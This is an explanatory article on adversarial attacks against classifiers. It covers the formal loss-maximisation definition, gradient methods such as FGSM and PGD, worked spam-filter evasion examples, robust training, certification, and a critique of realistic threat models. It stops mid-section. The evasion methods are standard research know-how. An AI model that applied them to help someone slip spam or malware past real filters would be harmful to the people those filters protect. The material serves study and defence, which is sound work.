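# Adversarial attacks defined as constrained loss maximisation, and how real attackers differ

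## Background: models, losses and attackers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning models fail, and how to stop them. Its best-known object is the adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err, such as a spam message worded to get past a filter. Most research papers treat such an attack mathematically, as a search among slightly altered copies of an input for the one on which the model does worst. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, argues that actual attackers use simpler tactics.

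### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. As Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (2018), developers choose a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than writing the rules by hand. They then set the parameters to minimise the prediction error over a large collection of inputs with known labels. This measure of error is called the loss. It is near zero when the model confidently gives the right label and grows as the model leans towards a wrong one.

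Spam filters are the simplest example. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* describes two common types, both of which reduce to a list of word weights and a threshold. Words more frequent in spam have positive weights, and words more frequent in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds the threshold.

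Suppose a hypothetical filter has a threshold of zero and gives "claim" a weight of 1.0 and "prize" a weight of 2.0. A spam message containing each word once, and no other weighted words, has a total of s = 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0. Logistic regression, one of the two types, also converts the total into a probability that the message is spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is about 0.95 here. The usual loss for a message that is spam is −ln p, which is about 0.05 here.

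| Word | Weight | In the message? | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | +1.0 | yes | −0.05 |
| prize | +2.0 | yes | −0.09 |
| meeting | −1.5 | no | +0.07 |
| agenda | −2.0 | no | +0.09 |

The last column is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each word it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the message contained a little more of that word; in this filter the rate equals −(1 − p) times the weight. A spammer who wants a higher loss reads off the answer: put in "agenda" and "meeting", take out "prize". With the two good words added and nothing removed, the total falls to −0.5, p falls to 0.38, the loss rises to 0.97, and the filter lets the message through. (A message cannot contain a hundredth of a word, so here the slopes only rank the candidates. Pixels, which take many values, suit the method better.)

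Developers also use a gradient, but they take it with respect to the weights, which they adjust during training to lower the loss on a fixed set of messages. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the message to raise the loss. If a filter only adds up weights, a good word helps the attacker in every message. A neural network passes its input through many nonlinear steps, so the direction that raises the loss varies from one input to the next, and the attacker has to recompute the gradient for each one.

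### Evasion, poisoning and theft

Here, "adversarial attack" means evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs of a finished model. The term is often also used for poisoning and model theft. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong weights, for instance by getting mislabelled messages into the mail used to train a filter. In model theft, or extraction, the attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to train a copy. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that theft can help with evasion, because the attacker can use the copy to work out adversarial inputs.

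*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, keeps these attacks separate. It lists evasion and several kinds of poisoning as violations of a model's integrity, and model extraction as a compromise of privacy. It reserves "evasion" for systems that predict a label or a number. For systems that generate text or images, it lists prompt injection instead, in which an attacker writes instructions that a language model follows against its operator's wishes. Evasion and prompt injection both work through the input of a trained model, so contests over language models belong to the same argument.

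### Threat models

A security assessment starts from a threat model, which describes the kind of attacker a system faces. Apruzzese and colleagues list the four elements most of the literature uses: goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Goodfellow illustrates the difference with an intruder at a building secured by face recognition, who needs the system to mistake him for someone with access, not just for any other person. A spam filter has only two labels, so the distinction disappears.

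An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features (the quantities that the model computes from a raw input, such as word counts), the learning algorithm and the final parameters. An attacker who knows all of these works in the white-box setting, and can rebuild the target on a private machine and so compute the gradient. Biggio and Roli (2017) value this setting in *Wild Patterns* because it puts an empirical upper bound on how far an attack can degrade the model.

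In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and can at most send queries, that is, submit inputs and observe the outputs. Goodfellow complains that papers use the term for very different amounts of access. Some let the attacker see probabilities, some only the final label, and some allow no queries at all. An attacker without queries can still train a substitute model on similar data, craft adversarial inputs against it and hope that they transfer to the target. Biggio and Roli add that nobody attacks from complete ignorance. Even a black-box attacker must find out roughly which features the model uses, since padding a malicious program with instructions that never execute, for example, achieves nothing against a detector that watches programs run.

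Lowd and Meek measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. They trained both types of filter on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get the median blocked spam message through.

- Random dictionary words made matters worse. Spammers already padded their mail with them, so on average such words raised the spam score.
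- Words that are frequent in ordinary English helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and on the collection of texts from which the attacker drew the list.
- Words frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam did far better: with the best collection for each filter, 112 words sufficed against one and 149 against the other.
- With test queries, 30 words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter.

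The querying attacker starts with one legitimate message and one spam message and swaps words, one at a time, until the label flips, which yields a message that the filter only just blocks. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to that message in turn and lists the words that change the label to "legitimate". The attack uses no gradient, although the list approximates the information a gradient would have provided. The figures come from simulated attacks on filters that the two researchers trained themselves, and they note that a spammer needs a user's access to the filter to query it.

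Capabilities are the changes that the attacker can make and how those changes reach the model. A malware author may add code but must keep the part that does the damage. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot distinguish attackers who can feed numbers directly to the model from those who can only change what is in front of a camera, for example by altering a road sign.

An attacker's strategy is how they use their knowledge and capabilities to reach their goal. Biggio and Roli write it as an optimisation problem whose solution is the best strategy for a fixed goal, knowledge and capabilities. An attacker can search for that solution by following a gradient or, less efficiently, by guessing.

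### The model and the system around it

Papers normally define all four elements in terms of the attacker's relation to a model. Apruzzese and colleagues regard this as a limitation because companies deploy machine-learning systems in which the model is one component. Other software prepares the model's input and processes its output. Some inputs never reach the model. For example, network-intrusion detectors commonly divert traffic that matches a known attack signature to a separate path that uses no machine learning.

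Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot trace a traffic sign through a self-driving car's camera, preprocessing, classifier and brakes. An altered stop sign that the classifier labels "yield" may cause dangerous driving, but only if the car lacks a failsafe such as a map of known stop signs. An attacker can therefore fool the model without achieving their goal, and one who finds a weakness elsewhere in the system may never need to fool the model.

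The system also determines what an attacker can learn. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if ordinary users cannot readily see it operating. Its users may get feedback late, or mixed with the effects of other systems, and may be unable to tell whether anything happened or why. The 30-word attack on spam filters would be hard to run against such a system because it depends on a clear verdict after every message.

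### From spam filters to images

Biggio and Roli date the field to work on spam in 2004. That year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* that filters worked well at first, but spammers then learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. They modelled the contest as a game in which every change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who alters a message only when passing the filter is worth more than the total penalty. To compute the best moves, they assumed that each side knows everything relevant about the other. A year later, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and replaced the all-knowing spammer with one who can only send queries.

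Gradient-based attacks entered the field through work on malware detection. Biggio and Roli recount that the security researchers Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025 per cent of malicious samples. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to their classifier's nonlinearity. Biggio, Roli and colleagues suspected that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too weak for this one. They used a gradient-based attack to evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

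Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the subject famous in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which grew out of research into how image networks represent what they see, not research into security. They used optimisation to look for the smallest change to the pixels of a correctly classified photograph that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that a person could hardly notice. In one set of examples, a leading network of the time labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich".

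Random noise was far less effective than designed changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, yet a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. Their designed changes were about one-sixteenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero. Many images altered this way also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, though the rate ranged from 2 to 87 per cent between pairs of small digit classifiers.

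By late 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures in two years, and they complained that a growing number of recent papers implicitly treated 2014 as the beginning of the subject. Small changes to photographs became the standard case, and researchers came to present resistance to small changes as security.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while co-writing the 2013 paper on image networks, says it has no standard definition. In that paper it meant an image with a barely perceptible change. He now prefers to use it much more broadly, for any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. For example, he took an ordinary phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag to confuse a vision model, which tagged it only as "material". He did not start from a clean original or alter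 any pixels. The broader definition also includes inputs that fail to cause a mistake, so a model's error rate on adversarial examples can be below 100 per cent.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also use the broad sense. They observe that most of the recent literature uses a narrower one, which covers only restricted, often small, changes to an input that the model had handled correctly. They doubt that errors caused by such changes pose a different security problem from any other error an attacker might exploit.

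The narrow sense is practical because researchers need to know the right answer to score a model on an altered image, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies and a computer can do the scoring. Goodfellow defends the exercise on those grounds, as a clear and difficult problem for basic research, but calls it a "toy game" and denies that it models real security situations. Biggio and Roli separately criticise the search for the smallest change that works. They argue that an attacker who can alter an input within some limit has no reason to stop at the first error, and will change it as much as the limit allows to make the model confidently wrong.

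Spammers were producing adversarial examples in the broad sense before anyone had the term. Does the narrow, mathematical version describe what attackers do?

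## The formal definition: a relation and a maximum loss

The narrow definition of an attack has two parts. A relation specifies which altered inputs an attacker may submit in place of a given original, and a search finds the one that gives the model the highest loss.

### The relation and the maximum

Call the original input the starting point, x, and its true label y. For a colour image, x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. The relation R holds between x and an altered input x′ if the rules allow the attacker to replace x with x′. All the inputs that R allows for a given x make up its perturbation set:

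S(x) = { x′ : R(x, x′) }

The model's parameters, θ, no longer change, since training has finished. Write L(θ, x′, y) for the loss when the model receives x′ and the right answer is y. The attacker's problem is to find

x_adv = arg max L(θ, x′, y), with x′ ranging over S(x)

"Arg max" means the input at which the loss is highest, rather than the highest loss itself. The attack succeeds if the model gives x_adv a label other than y. The formula uses the original label for every altered input, so it only makes sense if no allowed change alters the right answer.

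In the earlier example of a hypothetical spam filter, the message contains "claim" and "prize". Suppose the spammer may add at most one of the words "meeting" and "agenda". S(x) then has three members: the unchanged message, with a loss of 0.05; the message with "meeting" added, with a loss of 0.20; and the message with "agenda" added, with a loss of 0.31. The message with "agenda" has the highest loss, but the filter still blocks it. If the spammer may add both words, S(x) gains a fourth member, which has a loss of 0.97 and gets through. Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on both R and the filter.

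In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) write the relation as a function from an image to its set of allowed alterations. They point out that without any such restriction, an attacker could swap the image for a completely different one, and it would be meaningless to discuss how strong an attack is. They call the function a "threat model", a narrower use of the term than usual.

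The loss stands in for the attacker's goal, an error, because the predicted label stays constant and then jumps, which leaves no gradient to follow. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the true label. If this loss stays below ln 2, about 0.69, everywhere in S(x), then p is always above one half there and no allowed input can cause an error. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) builds on the fact that a small enough maximum loss guarantees that every allowed attack fails.

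When there are more than two labels, a high loss does not always mean an error. A ten-way classifier might give the true label a probability of 0.3 on one allowed image, for a loss of 1.20, and still be right because every other label scores lower. On another allowed image it might give the true label 0.45 and a rival 0.55, which is an error with a loss of only 0.80. An attacker who maximised this loss exactly would choose the first image and miss the error, so many attacks instead use the margin between the true label's score and the highest rival score.

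### Choosing the perturbation set

The most common perturbation set is a norm ball, which contains every input within a distance ε of x:

S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, with every value of x′ between 0 and 1 }

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three widely used norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much.

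Most of the figures below concern CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses the standard L∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps.

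An L2 limit lets the attacker change many values slightly or a few values by more. With ε = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can change all 3,072 values by a little over two of the 255 intensity steps each, or change a single value by half its range.

A norm ball is only one choice of S(x), and the definition works with any other.

| Perturbation set | What the attacker may change | Example of a limit |
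|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball | every value, each by a little | 8/255 per value |
| L2 ball | any values, within a total distance | 0.5 in total |
| L0 ball | a few pixels, by any amount | a fixed number of pixels |
| Rotation | the angle of the whole image | 7.5 degrees |
| Translation | the position of the whole image | 3.2 pixels |
| Recolouring | every colour, by one shared function | a maximum shift per colour |
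| Word swap | a word, replaced by a synonym throughout | a list of synonyms |

The limits for rotation and translation come from experiments by Jordan and colleagues. A picture shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but at every sharp edge a dark pixel replaces a light one. The change is therefore large in every norm, so a small norm ball does not contain the shifted picture.

Recolouring and the word swap follow an idea from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019). In their version, the attacker picks one function and applies it to every feature, so that all pixels of the same red become the same lighter red. This is stricter than a norm ball because equal pixels must change identically, but looser because each pixel can change more, since people tolerate a larger change if it is uniform. Attackers can also chain sets together, for example by recolouring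 an image and then adding a small change to each pixel. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that brightening or darkening any greyscale image that is not too dark, and then changing single pixels, can produce images that neither step could produce alone.

Carlini and Wagner say no distance measure perfectly matches what people perceive as similar, and they do not name a best one. They use the three norms because earlier work used them. A separate dispute concerns whether real attackers must satisfy any such relation.

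### Following the gradient

A spammer with two candidate words can check every member of S(x). With an L∞ limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so S(x) can contain 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits. That is too many to check, so attackers who know the model's parameters use the gradient instead.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the simplest method. Write the change as δ = x′ − x, and let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th input value. For small changes, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of δ:

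L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An L∞ limit restricts each δᵢ separately, to the range from −ε to ε. The attacker can therefore make each term as large as possible without regard to the rest, by choosing +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the list of slopes, and "sign" replaces each with +1 or −1. Every value moves by the full ε, and the predicted rise in loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). With an L2 limit, the same reasoning gives a step of length ε in the direction of the gradient.

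For logistic regression the method finds the true maximum, because the loss depends only on a score that is a straight-line function of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of the normal digits and 99 per cent of the altered ones, with ε = 0.25. That limit is large, but the images are almost purely black and white, and people could still read them. For a neural network the straight line is only an approximation, but one step still made one digit-reading network wrong 89.4 per cent of the time.

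A more careful attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts the steps, and α is the step size. Π is projection, which moves the result to the nearest point of S(x) if a step leaves that set. For an L∞ ball, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to between 0 and 1. The attacker usually starts at a random point in the ball and may repeat the procedure from other starting points. The testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) has typical default settings of 100 steps of 2/255 each. Four such steps are enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge, and the rest let the attacker correct earlier choices.

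The same approach works for other perturbation sets if the loss changes smoothly with whatever the attacker controls. For rotations, the attacker follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle. Words can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, so in text attacks the gradient can at best suggest which swaps to try.

PGD climbs to a local maximum, a point from which no small step raises the loss, but S(x) may contain a higher one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the ball, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They accept that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist, but think such an attack would be unlikely to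 find them.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models to explain how changes too small to see can reverse a classifier's decision. A hypothetical classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images multiplies each of the 3,072 input values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive.

An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts 8/255, about 0.031, wherever the weight is positive and adds it wherever the weight is negative. Each value then contributes a fall of 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.0003. That is negligible alone, but all 3,072 contributions point the same way:

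3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A picture that scored 0.9, which logistic regression would convert into a 71 per cent probability of "cat", now scores −0.06, so the classifier no longer labels it "cat".

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change, and keep the size at 8/255. About half of the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and the standard deviation is

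√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The square root appears because the variances of independent contributions add. With n inputs, the variance is n times that of a single contribution, so the standard deviation of the random change grows in proportion to √n. The designed change grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between them is √n, which is about 55 for 3,072 inputs. Random noise would need a shift of 52 standard deviations to flip the same picture. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast in the neural networks they tested.

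The example exaggerates how far networks behave like linear models. Many modern networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear in pieces and bends wherever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their gradient-sign versions lay on different pieces, and that the tested networks bent more often in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. This finding contradicts the claim that networks fail because they are locally linear, though small changes to the input can still add up as the example describes. The bends are also a reason to recompute the gradient at every step.

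### Targeted attacks and smallest changes

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t looks for the allowed input with the lowest loss against t:

x_adv = arg min L(θ, x′, t), with x′ ranging over S(x)

The same gradient methods apply with the sign of the step reversed. The difficulty depends on the target label t. A network may readily confuse a cat with a dog but not with a lorry, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest, and one chosen at random.

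An older form of the problem has no fixed limit. Written out, the smallest-change search of Szegedy and colleagues is

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here f is the function from an input to the model's label. The condition f(x + δ) = t gives a gradient method nothing to follow, so they moved it into the quantity to minimise:

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t)

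The constant c sets how heavily larger changes are penalised. If c is too high, the best solution is to leave the image alone, and if it is too low, the change is bigger than it needs to be. They tried a series of values to find one that gave a small change with the intended label. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl), but a neural network's loss has many dips, so the answer is an approximation.

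Carlini and Wagner replaced the loss in this formula with a margin between raw scores, the numbers a network computes before it converts them into probabilities. Their term is positive while any other label outscores t and zero once t has the highest score, so the attacker gains nothing by raising the network's confidence in t any further.

Let r₀ be the size of the smallest change that causes any error on x. An attacker with a norm-ball limit of ε can cause an error exactly when r₀ ≤ ε. Knowing r₀ for every test image would therefore give the result of a fixed-limit attack for every ε. In practice, researchers have to estimate r₀ by running attacks, and the fixed-limit search usually takes less compute.

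### Training against the maximum

The definition also gives developers something to train against. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x′, y), with x′ ranging over S(x) ]

E is the average over examples (x, y) drawn from the kind of data the model will receive. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on x itself. Here the developer assumes that an attacker will first replace each x with the member of S(x) that gives the highest loss, and chooses the parameters that minimise the average of these losses. This is called min-max training because it nests a maximisation over S(x) inside a minimisation over the parameters.

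In practice, the developer runs PGD on each example in a training batch against the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples. The developer repeats both steps for the next batch, using the updated parameters. Under their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46 per cent of test images correctly, and their digit network classified more than 89 per cent correctly. Their networks needed much more capacity to resist attack than to classify unaltered images.

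Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on gradient-sign images, made with the one-step attack, reduced its errors on such images far more than training it on images with random noise added. A network trained with a random change of ±ε to each pixel still misclassified 86.2 per cent of gradient-sign images, compared with 17.9 per cent for a network trained on gradient-sign images.

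Robust training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained models of the same design, and finds accuracy gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points for L∞ training. A developer who expects few attacks may reasonably choose normal training instead.

### Robust accuracy

The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs x for which the model gives the right label to every member of S(x). In practice, researchers measure the share that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack they have tried. Since S(x) normally includes x itself, an input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure, and robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

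The score takes the worst case over the altered versions of each image, then averages over images. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that this is "not truly worst case", because the starting points are a random sample of ordinary data. An attacker who can choose the starting point needs only one image that the model gets wrong, and can then submit it repeatedly.

He gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary error rate of 2 per cent and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker sends unaltered test images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then sends that image for the remaining 9,950. The classifier is wrong about 99.5 per cent of the time. For that figure to be 5 per cent, its ordinary error rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Robust training does not help here, and may hurt slightly if it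 raises the ordinary error rate.

High robust accuracy therefore means that an attacker who has to start from a random image will probably fail. It is the right measure for an attacker who must use a particular starting image, but it is much less informative about one who can choose among many, a possibility that Gilmer and colleagues also raise.

### Why nobody computes the exact maximum

A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, and finding the maximum over a single linear piece is easy. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ pieces, one for each on-off pattern, and in the worst case an exact method may have to consider a large share of them.

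Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this difficulty is fundamental. They studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that meets given linear conditions on input and output, such as "within this L∞ ball" and "the wrong label scores higher". They showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT into such a problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. No known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The network problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for 3-SAT and thousands of other problems of this kind.

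Even approximating r₀ is hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* for distance measured as the sum of all the changes. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a value within a factor of r₀ better than about the logarithm of the number of neurons, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

The question can stay hard even when the architecture is very simple. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that take a single number between 0 and 1 and have very few neurons per layer, but any number of layers. The question is already NP-complete with four neurons per layer. The proof encodes a list of true-or-false values in the digits of the input, which the layers read in turn. The question is easy with one neuron per layer, and the cases of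 two and three remain open.

These results concern the hardest networks that anyone could construct. A trained image classifier might be easier to check, but exact methods have been slow in practice. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, could take a few hours to check a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons and only five input neurons.

Researchers therefore search S(x) for an altered image that fools the model. Finding one proves that S(x) contains an error. If the attack finds none, S(x) may contain no errors, or the search may have missed them. Measured robust accuracy is therefore either correct or too high.

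Whether an attack finds an adversarial example depends heavily on how it searches. Carlini and Wagner attacked the same digit classifier with seven different objectives in place of the loss. Against randomly chosen target labels, four of them found an adversarial example for every image. The other three, all based on the network's probabilities, succeeded on between 44 and 74 per cent of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range. The weakest combination therefore missed adversarial examples for more than half of the images. Researchers have since used stronger searches to break many claimed defences.

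### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no member of S(x) changes the model's label. To avoid checking the exponential number of patterns, the prover replaces the network with a simpler approximation whose possible outputs are guaranteed to include every output the network can produce on S(x).

Weng and colleagues do this with straight lines. Starting from the limits on the input, they work out a lowest and a highest possible value, l and u, for the number z that enters each ReLU unit. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and passes z through. If u is at most zero, it is always off. Otherwise its output lies between two parallel lines:

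u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

If z can range from −1 to 3, for instance, the output lies between 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). Repeating this layer by layer gives lower and upper bounds on every final score. If the true label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound, no attack within the ball can succeed. The prover tests larger and smaller balls to find a radius that is certainly no greater than r₀.

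The bounds are loose. At z = 0 the unit outputs exactly zero, but the bounds allow anything up to 0.75, and such errors accumulate over the layers. On small networks, the certified radii were two to three times smaller than the exact values from Reluplex, but the method ran more than 10,000 times faster.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Papers such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) report both, so readers can see the range that contains the true value.

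Certified accuracy falls quickly as the ball grows. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) certifies 44.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75 and 12.5 per cent at 2.0, with the same level of added random noise.

A robustness proof also covers only the classifier as described mathematically. Most certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every intermediate result. When *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) accounts for this rounding, the certified accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier drops from 36 per cent to 28 per cent at best.

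### Claims that others can check

Once researchers agree on S(x), the test images and the attack, they can compare models trained by different groups. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard on this basis and evaluated more than 120 models. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed collection of white-box and black-box attacks. In an earlier large study, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for almost every defence. *Auto-ART* uses ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21 to 70.69 per cent at ε = 8/255.

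Testing a model against several attacks is stricter than testing it against any one of them, if an image counts as safe only when the model withstands them all. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) scores its models this way on four attacks and the unaltered image, and reports AutoAttack results separately. Like any search, a fixed collection of attacks can still miss adversarial examples, since a new defence may happen to resist those particular attacks.

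The definition also makes claims testable in a way that "secure against attackers" is not. If a developer claims 60 per cent robust accuracy for a given S(x), a critic can refute it by producing allowed images that bring accuracy below that figure, and anyone can check them by running the model. Mądry and colleagues invited such attempts by publishing their networks as a challenge to other researchers.

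Measured robustness holds only for the perturbation set used to measure it. Jordan and colleagues found that networks trained against small pixel changes remained vulnerable to small shifts and distortions of the image, and that networks trained against shifts and distortions remained vulnerable to pixel changes. Laidlaw and Feizi used attacks that included recolouring to reduce the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier to 5.7 per cent, although it had been trained to resist small changes to individual pixels.

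## What the definition assumes about the attacker's input

A robust accuracy score helps a developer judge security only if real attackers pick their inputs from the perturbation set. Gilmer and colleagues worked out the rules assumed in well over fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all used the same ones. Under these rules, the attacker receives an ordinary input drawn at random, may change it within a norm ball, and wins if the model makes an error. They looked for people with a reason to attack a machine-learning system and asked whether those people face the same rules.

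### Five kinds of input

Their comparison rests on the attacker's action space, meaning the inputs that the attacker can submit. They distinguish five.

| Action space | Starting point | What the input must satisfy | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | given to the attacker | people cannot tell it from the original | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | given to the attacker | it still has the original's content | pirated sports stream |
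| Non-suspicious input | the attacker's choice | it seems ordinary to people | hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | the attacker's choice | it carries a certain kind of content | spam |
| Unconstrained input | the attacker's choice | nothing | stolen phone |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The attacker has to start from the footage of this match, because that is what the audience wants to see. But viewers tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border, and pirates already make such changes or film a television screen. The viewers want the stream to get past the software too, so the attacker has no reason to hide the changes from them.

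A voicemail or a television advertisement could contain a command that makes a home voice assistant unlock a door or buy something. The recording needs to sound harmless only if someone is listening and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. Gilmer and colleagues concede that these conditions may not hold in practice. The attacker could slightly alter a clean recording or make a new one.

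A spammer can send any message that delivers the advertisement. Some spammers put the advertisement in an image they compose themselves, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Malware authors can similarly change their programs in any way that keeps the harmful function.

A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera. The thief may need to build a physical object such as a mask, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that need as a separate restriction on the attacker's tools.

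### Does anyone need an invisible change?

The researchers reviewed the examples that other papers had used as motivation and could not find a convincing case in which the attacker needs an indistinguishable change. In one example, a driver subtly alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. A person would then check the photograph and read the plate correctly. A spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs would defeat the human reviewer as well. In another, a fraudster alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than people do. The bank would reverse the payment sooner than it would for an ordinary forgery, because a teller could see the mismatch. Altered road signs, the most common example, do not require an invisible change either.

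A subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. However, an attacker who cannot cause an error with an invisible change can try a visible one.

A search for examples cannot prove that none exist. Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches and ask researchers who claim a security benefit to give at least one realistic scenario in which the rules they study would apply.

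Most of the attackers in the table can also make small changes. A change that nobody can see preserves a video's content, so the pirate can use one against a detector that fails on such changes. A defender therefore needs resistance within a norm ball, but this can be a small part of what the defender needs. Gilmer and colleagues found that a digit classifier known for resisting small changes failed every time when they altered only the background.

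### Who chooses the starting point

Under the standard rules, the attacker must alter a randomly chosen image. How much this matters depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly. Goodfellow compares two cases in his 2019 paper.

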